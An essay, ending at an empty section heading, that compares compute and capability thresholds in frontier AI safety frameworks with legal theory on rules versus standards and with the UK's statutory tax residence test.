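# Capability and compute thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks as legal bright lines

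## What a safeguard trigger is and what lawyers mean by a bright line

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, most of the large ones have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the steps it will take if a model has them. The step is usually to add safeguards, and sometimes to stop work. Safeguards are measures against misuse, theft or loss of control of a model, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, limits on access, monitoring, and security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy).

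Most frameworks depend on triggers. A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that obliges a developer to add safeguards, report or stop once a model meets it. Some writers call this a tripwire. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union now use triggers too. Lawyers have studied such conditions for far longer, in speed limits and tax schedules, and call the simplest kind a bright line.

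Frontier safety frameworks address very large harms. The first version of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, covered catastrophes on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses almost the same figures. The companies deal with bias, misinformation and ordinary fraud outside these policies.

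### Where the if-then commitment came from

Anthropic credited the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, with helping to develop the idea. A week later the group published its own account. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) says a developer should state what level of capability it can handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones.

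METR gives the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols. Its developer would need to make sure that no user could get such help from the model, and that nobody could steal the weights and remove the restrictions. Without reliable restrictions on use, the developer would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff. Without adequate security, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and build no further models with such abilities until its security was good enough.

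Part of the attraction was political. METR hoped that people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it much too early to worry could both accept a promise of the form "if tests find this ability, then we do that". The promise requires little if the danger never appears, but it works only if the tests are accurate, a condition METR itself emphasized.

Anthropic modelled its levels of safeguards loosely on biosafety levels, the American government's graded standards for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic pointed out where the model fails: the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, whereas the company was writing requirements for systems nobody had built. So it defined only the next level in detail and undertook to define each later one before training models that would need it. It also committed itself to pause whenever its ability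 to build stronger models outran its ability to protect them. In Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called this pause perhaps the most notable part. (It has since rewritten much of the policy.)

The idea then spread fast. The British government issued guidance on "responsible capability scaling" in October 2023, and *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, measured Anthropic's policy against it. OpenAI published a first framework before the end of the year, and Google DeepMind followed. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies, nine of them with capability thresholds.

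California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), as METR quotes it, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Both the law and the code require thresholds but let developers set them. METR had earlier hoped that company policies would serve as a testbed for regulation, and had warned that voluntary commitments alone would not contain the risks.

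Developers still propose new versions. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed on 30 November 2026, proposes safety standards that all developers would share. Its central demand is that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold. The education writer Stephen Downes, in a commentary of the same title (Downes, 2026), thought this a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". He gives no argument in his one line of commentary, but the suspicion is fairly common. Whether it is fair depends on how precisely the threshold is defined and who decides that a model has crossed it.

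### Capability thresholds and compute thresholds

A capability threshold is a trigger defined by what a model can do. One example is in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July. A model meets that threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe, and to use them.

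A compute threshold is a trigger defined by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. SB 53 counts a model as a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Both of these use a proxy, a measurable fact that stands in for the harm their makers care about. Regulators in some industries can set limits closer to the harm itself. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* gives the example of aviation, where authorities set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do so because aircraft have flown for a long time and engineers understand how they fail. AI has no such record, so a threshold set directly at a level of risk would rest on very rough guesses.

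Compute is a plausible substitute because it is fairly easy to count and models trained with more of it have, so far, tended to be more capable. But better algorithms now produce dangerous abilities with less compute, and a model trained with a lot of compute can be harmless. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends compute only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. It prefers capability thresholds as a compromise because they are closer to the harm than compute and easier to measure than risk, though they can miss how people will actually use a system after release. The Forum's reasoning seems sound, although its preference is unsurprising for an industry body whose members write capability thresholds themselves.

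### Rules, standards and bright lines

A legislature that wants fewer road deaths can forbid driving faster than 100 km/h, or it can tell people to drive at a reasonable speed.

The 100 km/h limit is a rule because the legislature fixes its content before anyone drives. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, whose content a police officer or judge works out when applying it to a particular driver on a particular road. Drivers know in advance what the rule allows, which leaves little to argue about in court. A court applying the standard can take account of fog, an empty motorway or a passenger in labour, but there is more argument and less certainty. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed this trade-off in terms of costs.

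A bright line is a simple rule that depends on one or a few facts anyone can check. Many rules are not bright lines. For example, a tax provision with nine conditions and four exceptions may be fully fixed in advance and still take a specialist a week to apply.

By these definitions, a compute threshold is close to a bright line. A developer can estimate the number of operations before a training run begins, and two people with the same records should reach nearly the same total. Capability thresholds are harder to classify. A company writes one before the model exists, as a legislature writes a rule in advance, but someone must later decide whether the model helps a novice "significantly", a word whose meaning is no more fixed than that of "reasonable".

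Early guidance from the British government asked for thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025). That is very nearly the definition of a bright line. Pistillo also collects complaints that the frameworks fall short of this standard. One is that reasonable people could disagree about the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" in the first version of OpenAI's framework. Anthropic (2026) has since conceded much of the point, reporting that it found its pre-set levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

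A threshold that includes a number can still depend on judgement. OpenAI sets one of its highest thresholds at the point where AI produces a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. Applying this threshold requires judging what counts as a generational improvement, even though OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example.

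### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Any trigger that relies on a proxy will sort some cases wrongly. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it catches cases that do not pose the risk it is aimed at, such as a driver who breaks the speed limit by doing 105 km/h on a dry, empty motorway but endangers hardly anyone. They call it under-inclusive when it misses cases that do pose that risk, such as a driver who obeys the limit at 95 km/h in thick fog and may kill someone.

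| | The trigger catches the model | The trigger does not catch the model |
|---|---|---|
| **The model is dangerous** | Correct: safeguards go where they are needed | Under-inclusion: for example, a small model with harmful abilities that falls below a compute threshold |
| **The model is not dangerous** | Over-inclusion: for example, a very large model with only benign abilities | Correct: the developer carries on without the extra burden |

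If the proxy and the tests stay the same, moving the line reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A lower compute threshold catches more small dangerous models, but also more harmless ones. Reducing both errors requires a better proxy or a better measurement.

Those two remedies address different problems. Even with a perfectly accurate speed camera, the limit may still catch a harmless driver at dawn, because speed is an imperfect guide to danger. A badly calibrated camera adds measurement errors. Most of the trouble with compute thresholds is that compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. Capabilities track danger more closely, but the tests for them are poor, and METR worried from the start that nobody might manage to build tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

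The table sorts models, but safeguards must also distinguish among users and requests, and they can do this badly even when the trigger applies to the right model. In *Path to Astra*, an account of how it prepared a model with dangerous hacking abilities for release, OpenAI (2026) warned customers that its new protections might slow or halt legitimate work, including the work of people who defend computer systems and some tasks with no obvious connection to security. Over-inclusive safeguards therefore burden the public as well as the developer.

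### The parts of a trigger

METR divided a good policy into limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Comparison with law is easier if we also separate the risk from the proxy, and the proxy from the line drawn on it. Any trigger then has six parts. The table compares a speed limit with OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the trigger it applied to Astra.

| Part | Speed limit | OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold |
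|---|---|---|
| Risk aimed at | Deaths and injuries on the road | Catastrophic attacks, for instance on military or industrial systems |
| Proxy | Speed | Skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, or at planning and carrying out attacks |
| Measurement | Radar or camera | Benchmarks, and trials that experts run against well-protected software |
| Line | 100 km/h | Working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, without a person guiding the steps |
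| Consequence | A fine or a lost licence | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which it must apply during development as well as before release |
| Who applies it | Police and courts | An internal advisory group recommends, OpenAI's leadership decides, a committee of the board oversees |

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met the threshold. In further testing, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and while working through it Astra found and used two previously unknown ones. Experts also watched it break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. By 1 September,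 OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections, which it now judged sufficient. OpenAI released Astra two days later, its first model at that level, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

Deciding that the protections were sufficient was separate from finding that Astra had crossed the line. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes this as the usual arrangement, with one threshold for whether a model has a dangerous ability and another for whether the developer may go on to train or release it with safeguards in place. In OpenAI's framework, the second test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which a lawyer would call a standard. So even if the first threshold were a perfectly bright line, someone would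 still have to use judgement at the second.

The speed limit seems to differ most from OpenAI's threshold in the bottom row of the table. Drivers do not set the limit or measure their own speed to enforce it, whereas OpenAI wrote the threshold, built many of the tests, read the results and decided what it had to do in response. It can also change the text. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in mid-August, between the first warning about Astra and the final finding, that the company was rewriting the framework.

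Lawyers' experience with fixed triggers comes mostly from settings where one party sets the line and another has to comply with it. That experience has taught them to expect a simple line based on a crude proxy to be predictable and easy to apply, but to misclassify cases where the proxy doesn't track the danger. At first sight, this seems to explain the predictability and misclassification that compute thresholds have shown in practice. It is much less clear that it explains how capability thresholds have performed, since these are defined in words, measured with new methods, and usually applied by the party they bind.

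## How legal theory weighs rules against standards

A rule specifies in advance what the law requires in each situation it covers, while a standard leaves this to be worked out afterwards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) bases an economic comparison on this difference in timing and leaves aside the moral qualities people often attach to the two forms, such as harshness to rules and fairness to standards. The comparison depends on who has to work out the law's content, how often they have to do it, and whether people know the answer in time to act on it.

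### Three costs and the number of cases

Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the example of a manufacturer who wants to put a chemical by-product in a landfill near houses. One possible law lists the chemicals manufacturers may dump there, and another allows disposal "where reasonable".

To write a rule that lists specific chemicals, a regulator has to study a great many of them, including some that no factory will ever want to dump. Writing a standard such as "where reasonable" takes almost no research.

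Manufacturers then have to learn what the law requires of them. With the list, they look up the chemical. With the standard, they have to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the alternatives, and then guess what a court would make of it all. (Korobkin notes an exception. If "reasonable" just means what other firms in the trade do, the standard may be easier to learn than a complicated list.)

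In a dispute, a court applying the list only has to establish which chemical the manufacturer dumped, whereas a court applying the standard has to do much of the research that the regulator avoided, while each side pays its own experts.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A manufacturer who can't afford the research may dump something poisonous or pay to haul away something harmless. A careful judgment two years later comes too late to change either decision.

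The whole comparison fits in a short formula:

Total cost = *M* + *n* × (*L* + *qA* + *H*)

*M* is the cost of making the law, and *n* is the number of times someone plans an act it covers. *L* is the cost of learning what the law requires, *q* is the share of cases that reach a court, and *A* is the cost of applying the law there. *H* is the average loss, from harm or needless caution, for acts that the law failed to guide properly.

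Leave *H* at zero for now. The figures below are invented, and assume that one case in five goes to court.

| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Making the law (*M*) | $2,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Learning it, per case (*L*) | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Applying it, per court case (*A*) | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Learning and applying, averaged over all cases (*L* + *qA*) | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Total for 5 cases | $2,010,000 | $200,000 |
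| Total for 5,000 cases | $12,000,000 | $100,100,000 |

The rule costs ten times as much as the standard with 5 cases, because the regulator's $2 million of work is spread over so few, but about an eighth as much with 5,000. The two cost the same at about 106 cases, which is the extra cost of making the rule ($1.9 million) divided by the $18,000 it saves per case.

For a rule to be cheaper, the cases also have to be alike. If the 5,000 cases fell into 2,500 different kinds, and each kind needed its own $50,000 study, the rule would cost $125 million to write and the standard would once more be cheaper. Change over time also favors standards. In Korobkin's example, a safety device is too expensive to require one year and cheap enough the next. A rule about the device would need rewriting, whereas the standard "install precautions that are worth their cost" would give the right answer in both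 years.

Precedent somewhat blurs the contrast between rules and standards. Suppose a law requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments, and a court decides that an apartment without heating fails the test. If later courts follow that decision, the habitability standard now includes a rule requiring heating. Courts can therefore turn a standard into rules gradually, as real disputes reveal which questions need an answer. This works less well if disputes are rare, or if the first one would arise from a disaster.

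### Why simple rules misclassify

Kaplow argues that rules catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones when they are too simple. Many people instead attribute these errors to legislators fixing rules in advance, and believe that a standard avoids them because it can fit the case in hand. A speed limit of 100 km/h differs from "drive at a reasonable speed" in both timing and simplicity, since it is set in advance and takes account of only one fact. A harmless driver on an empty motorway is convicted because the limit is so simple. A legislature could write a long rule with separate limits for fog, rain, heavy traffic and the hour of the day. A court could also apply a standard crudely, by deciding after the event what speed was too fast but refusing to hear evidence about the weather.

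*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats level of detail and timing as separate features of any legal command, so a fair comparison of rules and standards changes one and holds the other constant.

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Diver imagines an official deciding when airline pilots should stop flying. The official wants a pilot to retire once the expected cost of the accidents he might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. Diver compares three ways to write the rule. The first forbids anyone to fly a commercial aircraft after his sixtieth birthday. The second forbids anyone to fly who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third consists of tables listing every disqualifying combination of age, experience, hours flown, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors.

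Diver judges legal texts by three qualities. A text is transparent if its audience agrees on what the words mean, accessible if people can apply it to a real situation without much trouble, and congruent if its results match the aim of the official who wrote it.

| | Transparent? | Accessible? | Congruent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retire at 60 | Yes | Yes | Poorly: it grounds many healthy pilots and may let some unfit younger ones fly |
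| "Unreasonable risk" | No | It looks easy, but may require as many medical inquiries as the tables | In principle, if everyone reads "unreasonable" as the official does |
| Medical tables | Yes | No | Possibly well |

Fixing one weakness tends to create another. Suppose the official keeps the age limit but exempts fit sixty-year-olds. An exemption for those who are "reasonably healthy" is vague. Diver's alternative, an exemption for those who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes, is perfectly clear but has little to do with flying. A proper medical exemption would require the tables again.

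The tables illustrate Kaplow's argument. The official fixes them entirely in advance, yet they may sort pilots quite accurately, though they are a nuisance to use. Diver also points out that vague texts produce errors too, because the people applying them misread them. Making a text more precise may replace mistakes in applying it with mistakes in drafting it.

He suggests measuring the three qualities by giving a sample of people hypothetical cases. Agreement among their answers would measure transparency, agreement with the official's intended answers would measure congruence, and the time they took would measure accessibility. When the British government asked for AI thresholds on which different observers would agree, it was asking for transparency, but such a threshold may still have little to do with danger.

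Kaplow's correction is limited because it assumes that the people writing a rule know which facts matter. When the American aviation authority adopted an age-60 limit for pilots in 1959, it conceded that the available data could not identify any particular age at which flying became hazardous. It chose 60 because it had no better basis for a limit. A more detailed rule would not have helped, since nobody had the medical knowledge to write one. When the relevant knowledge becomes available only later, fixing a rule's content early does cause errors.

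That rule survived repeated challenges even though age was a crude proxy. The pilots' union challenged it in court and lost, and the authority refused every petition for an exemption. Congress eventually ordered a medical study. In 1981 the study's panel reported that there was no convincing medical evidence for 60 or any other specific age, but it recommended keeping the rule because no available test predicted incapacity well enough to replace it.

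Diver also narrowly favoured keeping the age-60 rule for pilots. Between 500 and 1,000 pilots a year were by then reaching 60, and an individual hearing for each would have been expensive. But the pilots' union estimated that training a replacement cost $250,000. Diver thought even a modest saving on hearings was enough to justify the rule, because there were weighty considerations on both sides that nobody could measure. ACUS, the body that advises American federal agencies on procedure, also used the pilot rule as an example, and admitted that advice becomes harder to give once one accepts that regulations can be too specific. Congress raised the age to 65 in 2007. The rule lasted 48 years mainly because its critics had no better proxy to offer, and the lack of a better proxy is also the usual defence of compute thresholds.

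### How much precision to buy

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, had already treated precision as a matter of degree that carries a cost. Diver loosely borrowed from them a list of what that cost depends on: how well people comply, how many cases the text misclassifies, and how much it costs to write and apply. On this view, a lawmaker should keep adding detail as long as each addition saves more than it costs.

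Writing costs include the cost of getting people to agree. A large legislature whose members want different things will find it easier to agree on "unreasonable risk" than on a number, so Diver expects such bodies to choose vague formulas, especially when fewer people will take part in filling in the details. California's SB 53 and the European code of practice fit this pattern fairly well, since they leave most of the thresholds to developers. (The drafters may also simply not have known what numbers to write.)

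The economic approach has a poorer record at predicting how law will change. Johnston (1991), in *Uncertainty, Chaos, and the Torts Process*, reports that Posner expected law to become more precise as society and technology grew more complex. In many fields, judges instead replaced bright lines with tests that balance several factors. Johnston's own model predicts that law will keep alternating between rules and balancing tests. So it would be unwise to expect AI thresholds to become precise rules just because the field is maturing.

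### What makes something a rule, and why some scholars object

The economists treat a rule as a way of saving money. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), asks what makes something a rule. He imagines a restaurant with a sign that forbids dogs. The sign rests on the generalisation that dogs tend to annoy diners, which is true of many dogs but false of a well-trained guide dog. If the manager lets in every dog that seems quiet, the sign has no effect, because the manager is deciding each time whether the dog would annoy anyone. The sign is a rule only if the manager follows it even when it fails to serve its purpose. Schauer calls a generalisation that people treat in this way "entrenched".

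Any rule will therefore give the wrong result in some cases. But people who decide each case on its merits also make mistakes, some of them terrible. A rule stops them from making the best decision in some cases in order to prevent the worst decisions in others. Schauer thinks this trade-off can be sensible, particularly when we don't trust the decision-maker's judgement, and he accepts that people may override a rule when the reasons are exceptionally strong.

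Suppose an AI developer sets a threshold, and a model crosses it in the week of a planned release. The staff then find good reasons to think the model is safe anyway. They may be right, but if the company always acts on such reasons, its threshold is only advisory, and it loses the protection a fixed line offers against reasoning under commercial pressure.

Cass Sunstein's *Problems with Rules* (1995) lists ways entrenched rules can go wrong. Circumstances change and the rule becomes outdated. People who know exactly where the line is can do the same harm just outside it. Officials who find a rule intolerable often stop enforcing it without saying so, so they still exercise discretion, but out of sight.

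Regulators can answer the complaint about changing circumstances by revising the rule, though they incur *M* again each time. The objection that rules hide discretion seems weaker, because standards give officials at least as much discretion, and it is harder to show that an official has misapplied the word "reasonable" than that a driver doing 130 km/h has gone unpunished. Sunstein's complaint about evasion is the hardest to answer, because adding detail to a rule closes one gap and shows people where the next one is. Sunstein still favours choosing between rules and standards according to context.

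In 1976, Duncan Kennedy raised a more political objection. As Johnston summarises it, Kennedy argued that rules serve individualism and standards serve altruism. A rule leaves people free to pursue their own interests up to the line, while a duty such as good faith requires them to consider the other party. But this link doesn't always hold. A minimum wage is a rule that protects the weaker party, for example, and a standard that company directors need only exercise "reasonable business judgement" protects the stronger one. Several scholars attacked Kennedy's thesis, and Johnston reports that Kennedy apparently stopped believing in a strong relationship between the form of a law and the values it serves.

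Other scholars in Kennedy's movement, critical legal studies, argued that all legal language is indeterminate, so the choice between rules and standards matters less than it seems. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart had made a milder version of the point, that even a clear rule is uncertain at its edges. Johnston accepts this but denies that it makes rules and standards equivalent. In his model, a slightly blurred bright line gives people different incentives from an open balancing test. If he is right, a capability threshold that uses the vague phrase "significantly help" is still more than an instruction to be careful.

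### When only the developer knows what safety costs

Kaplow assumes that a regulator can find out what it needs to know if it spends enough. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, drop that assumption. In their model, firms know what a safety measure would cost them and the regulator doesn't. This gives standards a new advantage, because the regulator can watch what firms do before it decides what to require.

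The paper's main example is a bank regulator deciding whether to make banks hold more capital, which would make the whole financial system safer. In one worked case (with the paper's figures multiplied by 100), the public gains 50 for each bank that complies, while compliance costs some banks 10 and others 100. Ideally only the low-cost banks would comply, but the regulator must set a single requirement for all of them. It doesn't know what share of banks have low costs, and every share from none to all is equally likely.

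If the regulator uses a rule, it has to decide now. Its best guess is that half the banks have low costs, so the average cost is 55, more than the benefit of 50. It therefore requires nothing, and the public gets no benefit.

If the regulator uses a standard, it announces only that banks must take due care. The low-cost banks raise their capital because each suspects that many others also have low costs and that the regulator will end up being strict. The high-cost banks suspect the opposite and do nothing. If more than 55% of banks have raised their capital, the regulator makes the rest follow. Otherwise it settles on a low requirement, and the banks that raised their capital lower it again. Each change of course costs a bank 5, but the average gain is still 7.6 per bank. If extreme shares of low-cost banks are less likely, so that the regulator has less to learn, the gain falls to 4.6.

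This method works because no single bank can affect the count, so it fails when there is only one bank. A low-cost bank can then imitate a high-cost one in the hope of a lenient requirement, and the paper's basic model has no stable outcome in which the two kinds of bank reveal their costs by acting differently. If changing course later is also expensive, the bank can start with little capital, knowing that the regulator will not think it worthwhile to force a change. A regulator who believes that the bank's costs are probably low then does better to announce a strict rule before the bank acts. Standards can still be better than rules for a single bank when changing course is only moderately expensive, because the bank then starts with high capital and reduces it later only if its costs are high.

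Frontier AI is much closer to the case of one bank than to the case of many. A few large companies dominate the field, each knows far more than any government about what its safeguards cost, and each can expect its own conduct to influence what officials later regard as adequate. Whether a strict rule is better then depends heavily on how hard it is to add safeguards after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can still add a classifier or withdraw the model, but it cannot take back weights it has published. The theoretical model therefore supports firm rules more strongly for publishing weights than for offering access through a company's own service.

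Two of the paper's assumptions fit AI badly: that the regulator knows how much the public gains from each safeguard, and that enforcement is perfect and free. On enforcement, Almendares and Gilbert (2025) argue in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* that a standard can conceal how little capacity the state has to enforce the law, and that people may comply more as a result. The usual view is that people obey standards less because standards cost more to enforce. A new AI office with a small staff might benefit from this concealment, at least until companies learned how small it was.

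### What the theory predicts for frontier models

Frontier models have features that pull in different directions.

| Feature | Favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| There are few of them | Standards | Few cases share the cost of writing a rule |
| They differ in design and abilities | Standards | The right answer for one model may not fit the next |
| Abilities and tests change within months | Standards | A rule would need constant revision |
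| Nobody is sure what safeguards will cost | Standards | A regulator can learn from what developers do |
| A few large developers know their own costs | Rules, where safeguards are hard to add later | A developer can act first and leave officials little choice |
| Developers gain from a lenient reading | Rules | A fixed line leaves less room for wishful thinking |
| The harm could be enormous | Whichever form makes fewer mistakes | Mistakes cost far more than lawmaking |

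Counting the table's rows would support standards, and so does the closest precedent in Diver's article. In the 1970s the American official who chartered national banks received only about 120 formal applications a year and judged them by vague criteria, such as the needs of the community and the character of the applicants. Diver thought this reasonable because each decision was large and complicated, one small office made all of them, and their purpose was to predict how a new bank would turn out. He expects licences of this kind to have looser criteria than prohibitions. Deciding whether to release a frontier model is much more like deciding whether to charter a bank than like enforcing a speed limit.

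The charters also show that vague criteria let an official change policy substantially without changing much of the text. The approval rate rose from 18% in 1967 to 66% in 1973, fell to 45% in 1977 and rose to 88% in 1980, while the published criteria remained vague. A Senate committee complained that the system invited charges of favouritism.

Diver's article gives another reason to expect loose wording. Agencies' rules for their own staff can be vaguer than their rules for the public, because staff share the same training and a supervisor can correct them. A company's framework is largely an instruction to its own employees. But Diver notes that American courts have demanded clearer policies for inspections, because those affect outsiders, who need to know what to expect. Outsiders have at least as much at stake in whether a company applies its framework properly as they do in inspections.

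The last row of the table matters most, and it weakens the argument from frequency. In the invented figures, the rule cost $1.81 million more than the standard with 5 cases, or $362,000 per case, which seemed decisive while *H* was zero. But Anthropic's first policy covered harm on the scale of $100 billion. If a rule reduced the chance of a catastrophe that size by four in a million for each model, it would be worth the extra money even with 5 models. If a standard reduced the chance by the same amount instead, it would be worth having even with 5,000. When the potential harm is this large, the choice depends almost entirely on which form makes fewer serious mistakes, and the cost of writing and applying the law hardly matters.

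Diver's own advice on that question splits. Where people can hide harmful conduct, as with the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals, he expects clear rules, because they make evasion harder. Where misclassification is very costly, he expects flexible or intricate ones. Frontier models meet both conditions. A standard seems better if the main danger is that a model will do something the drafters never thought of, and a rule seems better if the main danger is that a company will talk itself into a release. People who disagree about thresholds often seem to disagree about which of these is likelier, and legal theory can't settle that for them. (Nor does it say how many false alarms one missed danger is worth, which takes a separate calculation.)

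Because the harm could be so severe, someone has to decide what safety requires before a model is released. A court that applies a standard after a catastrophe can't undo it, and the company responsible may be unable to pay for it. The need to decide early doesn't itself favor bright lines, though some people treat it as an argument for them, because a licensing official can judge each application on its merits before release. Kaplow's contrast between before and after leaves room for this middle course, in which someone works out what safety requires of a particular model after the developer builds it but before the public gets access.

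The choice between rules and standards also depends on what counts as a case. Developers around the world carry out a great many training runs, nearly all of them of no concern, and a detailed inquiry into each would be absurd. The theory favours a bright line that is easy to apply there, and the Frontier Model Forum would use compute as one. That leaves perhaps a few dozen models a year, each different from the last, and for these the frequency argument favours judgement. After release, users send a popular model many millions of requests a day, too many to weigh individually, so the developer has to decide in advance which ones its safeguards will block.

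## What fixed tests in tax law gained and lost

In April 2013 Britain replaced a standard for tax residence with a fixed test, so the two can be compared on the same question in the same country. UK residents usually owe tax on at least some of their foreign income and capital gains, while non-residents don't. Residence can therefore change the tax bill by millions for someone who has homes in three countries and is selling a company.

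### Residence before 2013

Parliament had never fully defined residence, so judges defined it case by case. Anyone who spent 183 days of a tax year in the UK was resident, but below that number residence was often unclear. The test in a 1928 case was whether a person who had left still had a "settled or usual abode" in the UK. In a 1986 case, it was whether he had made a "distinct break" in the pattern of his life there. Officials had to consider family, property, work and habits together, and nobody could say how much weight each carried. HM Treasury conceded in *Statutory definition of tax residence* (2011), the consultation paper that proposed the change, that some people could not be sure whether they were resident.

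The tax authority (now HM Revenue and Customs, or HMRC) published guidance in a booklet called IR20, in various versions from 1973 to 2009. According to passages quoted in Spinney (2011), *Case Comment*, a person who had gone abroad for a settled purpose would count as non-resident if he stayed away for at least a whole tax year and his visits home came to less than 183 days in any year and averaged less than 91 days a year. Many people took the 91-day limit for a bright line.

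One of them was a businessman called Gaines-Cooper, who bought a house in the Seychelles in 1975 and ran companies in several countries. He spent about three months a year in the UK, never more than 91 days according to New Law Journal, and had a house available there for almost the whole period. His wife and son lived in the UK during school terms. HMRC decided that he had been resident for eleven years running, and the litigation over this lasted from 2006 to 2011.

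By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, earlier rulings had settled that he was resident under the ordinary law. He argued that he was entitled to more generous treatment under IR20. HMRC agreed that its booklet was binding, so the dispute was over what it meant. In *R (on the application of Davies and another) v The Commissioners* (2011), the UK Supreme Court ruled against him by four to one. The majority held that an "ordinarily sophisticated taxpayer" who read the whole booklet would have understood that he needed to make a distinct break, and that officials might have to weigh all his circumstances to see whether he had. If that reading was wrong, they added, the booklet was too unclear for any taxpayer to rely on. Lord Mance, dissenting, thought it would be remarkable to require a distinct break that the booklet never clearly mentioned.

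Lord Mance seems to have had the better argument on the wording, but HMRC had the better one on the purpose of the tax, since a man with a house, a wife and a son in the country hadn't clearly left it. The 91-day figure looked like a fixed rule, like the "no dogs" sign in Frederick Schauer's restaurant example, but officials still judged each case individually. Giving officials the discretion of a standard while appearing to offer taxpayers a rule is probably worse than openly using either one.

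### The Statutory Residence Test

The UK Treasury considered deciding tax residence by counting days alone, but rejected this because people could become non-resident by cutting back their visits while keeping their house, job and family in the country. A few of the 117 respondents to the consultation still preferred a pure day count because it would be simpler. The government kept to its plan, and *Finance Act 2013, Schedule 45* (2013) combines days with a short list of connections called ties.

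A taxpayer must first check the automatic tests that make a person non-resident, for instance because he works full-time abroad and limits his visits. If none applies, he checks the automatic tests for residence, which he meets if he spent 183 days in the UK, worked there full-time, or had a home there and no home abroad that he used much. If he meets none of those either, he counts his ties to the UK. *RFIG20510*, a page of HMRC's manual, lists four: family, accommodation, work, and a "90-day tie" for people who spent more than 90 days in the UK in either of the two previous tax years. People who were recently resident also count a fifth if they spent more time in the UK than in any other country.

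| Days in the UK this tax year | Ties that make a recent resident (any of the last three years) resident again | Ties that make anyone else resident |
|---|---|---|
| Under 16 | Never resident | Never resident |
| 16 to 45 | 4 | Never resident |
| 46 to 90 | 3 | 4 |
| 91 to 120 | 2 | 3 |
| 121 to 182 | 1 | 2 |
| 183 or more | Always resident | Always resident |

The more time someone spends in the country, the fewer ties it takes to make them resident. Losing residence is also harder than avoiding it in the first place, because the Treasury wanted residence to be "adhesive", as it had been under the old cases.

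A man with a life like Gaines-Cooper's, who was resident last year, would quite likely be resident under today's test too. His house and family in the UK count as two ties, and he has a third if he spends more time there than in any other country. With three ties, he becomes resident on his 46th day. Gaines-Cooper could not have calculated when his break had become distinct, but this man could work out his position by counting days before the tax year began, and could change the result by staying for 45 days instead of 90. He would also need to spend at least 30 days at a home abroad, or one of the automatic tests might make him resident.

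Theory had little to do with where the lines were drawn. The Treasury first proposed that a recent resident should automatically count as non-resident only if they spent fewer than 10 days in the country. Respondents objected that this would catch someone who had left for good and came back for a two-week holiday. HM Treasury's *Statutory definition of tax residence and reform of ordinary residence* (2012) reports that respondents suggested limits ranging from 20 to 90 days but reached no consensus. The government accepted the point about holidays, allowed 15 days and refused to go further.

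### Disputes since 2013

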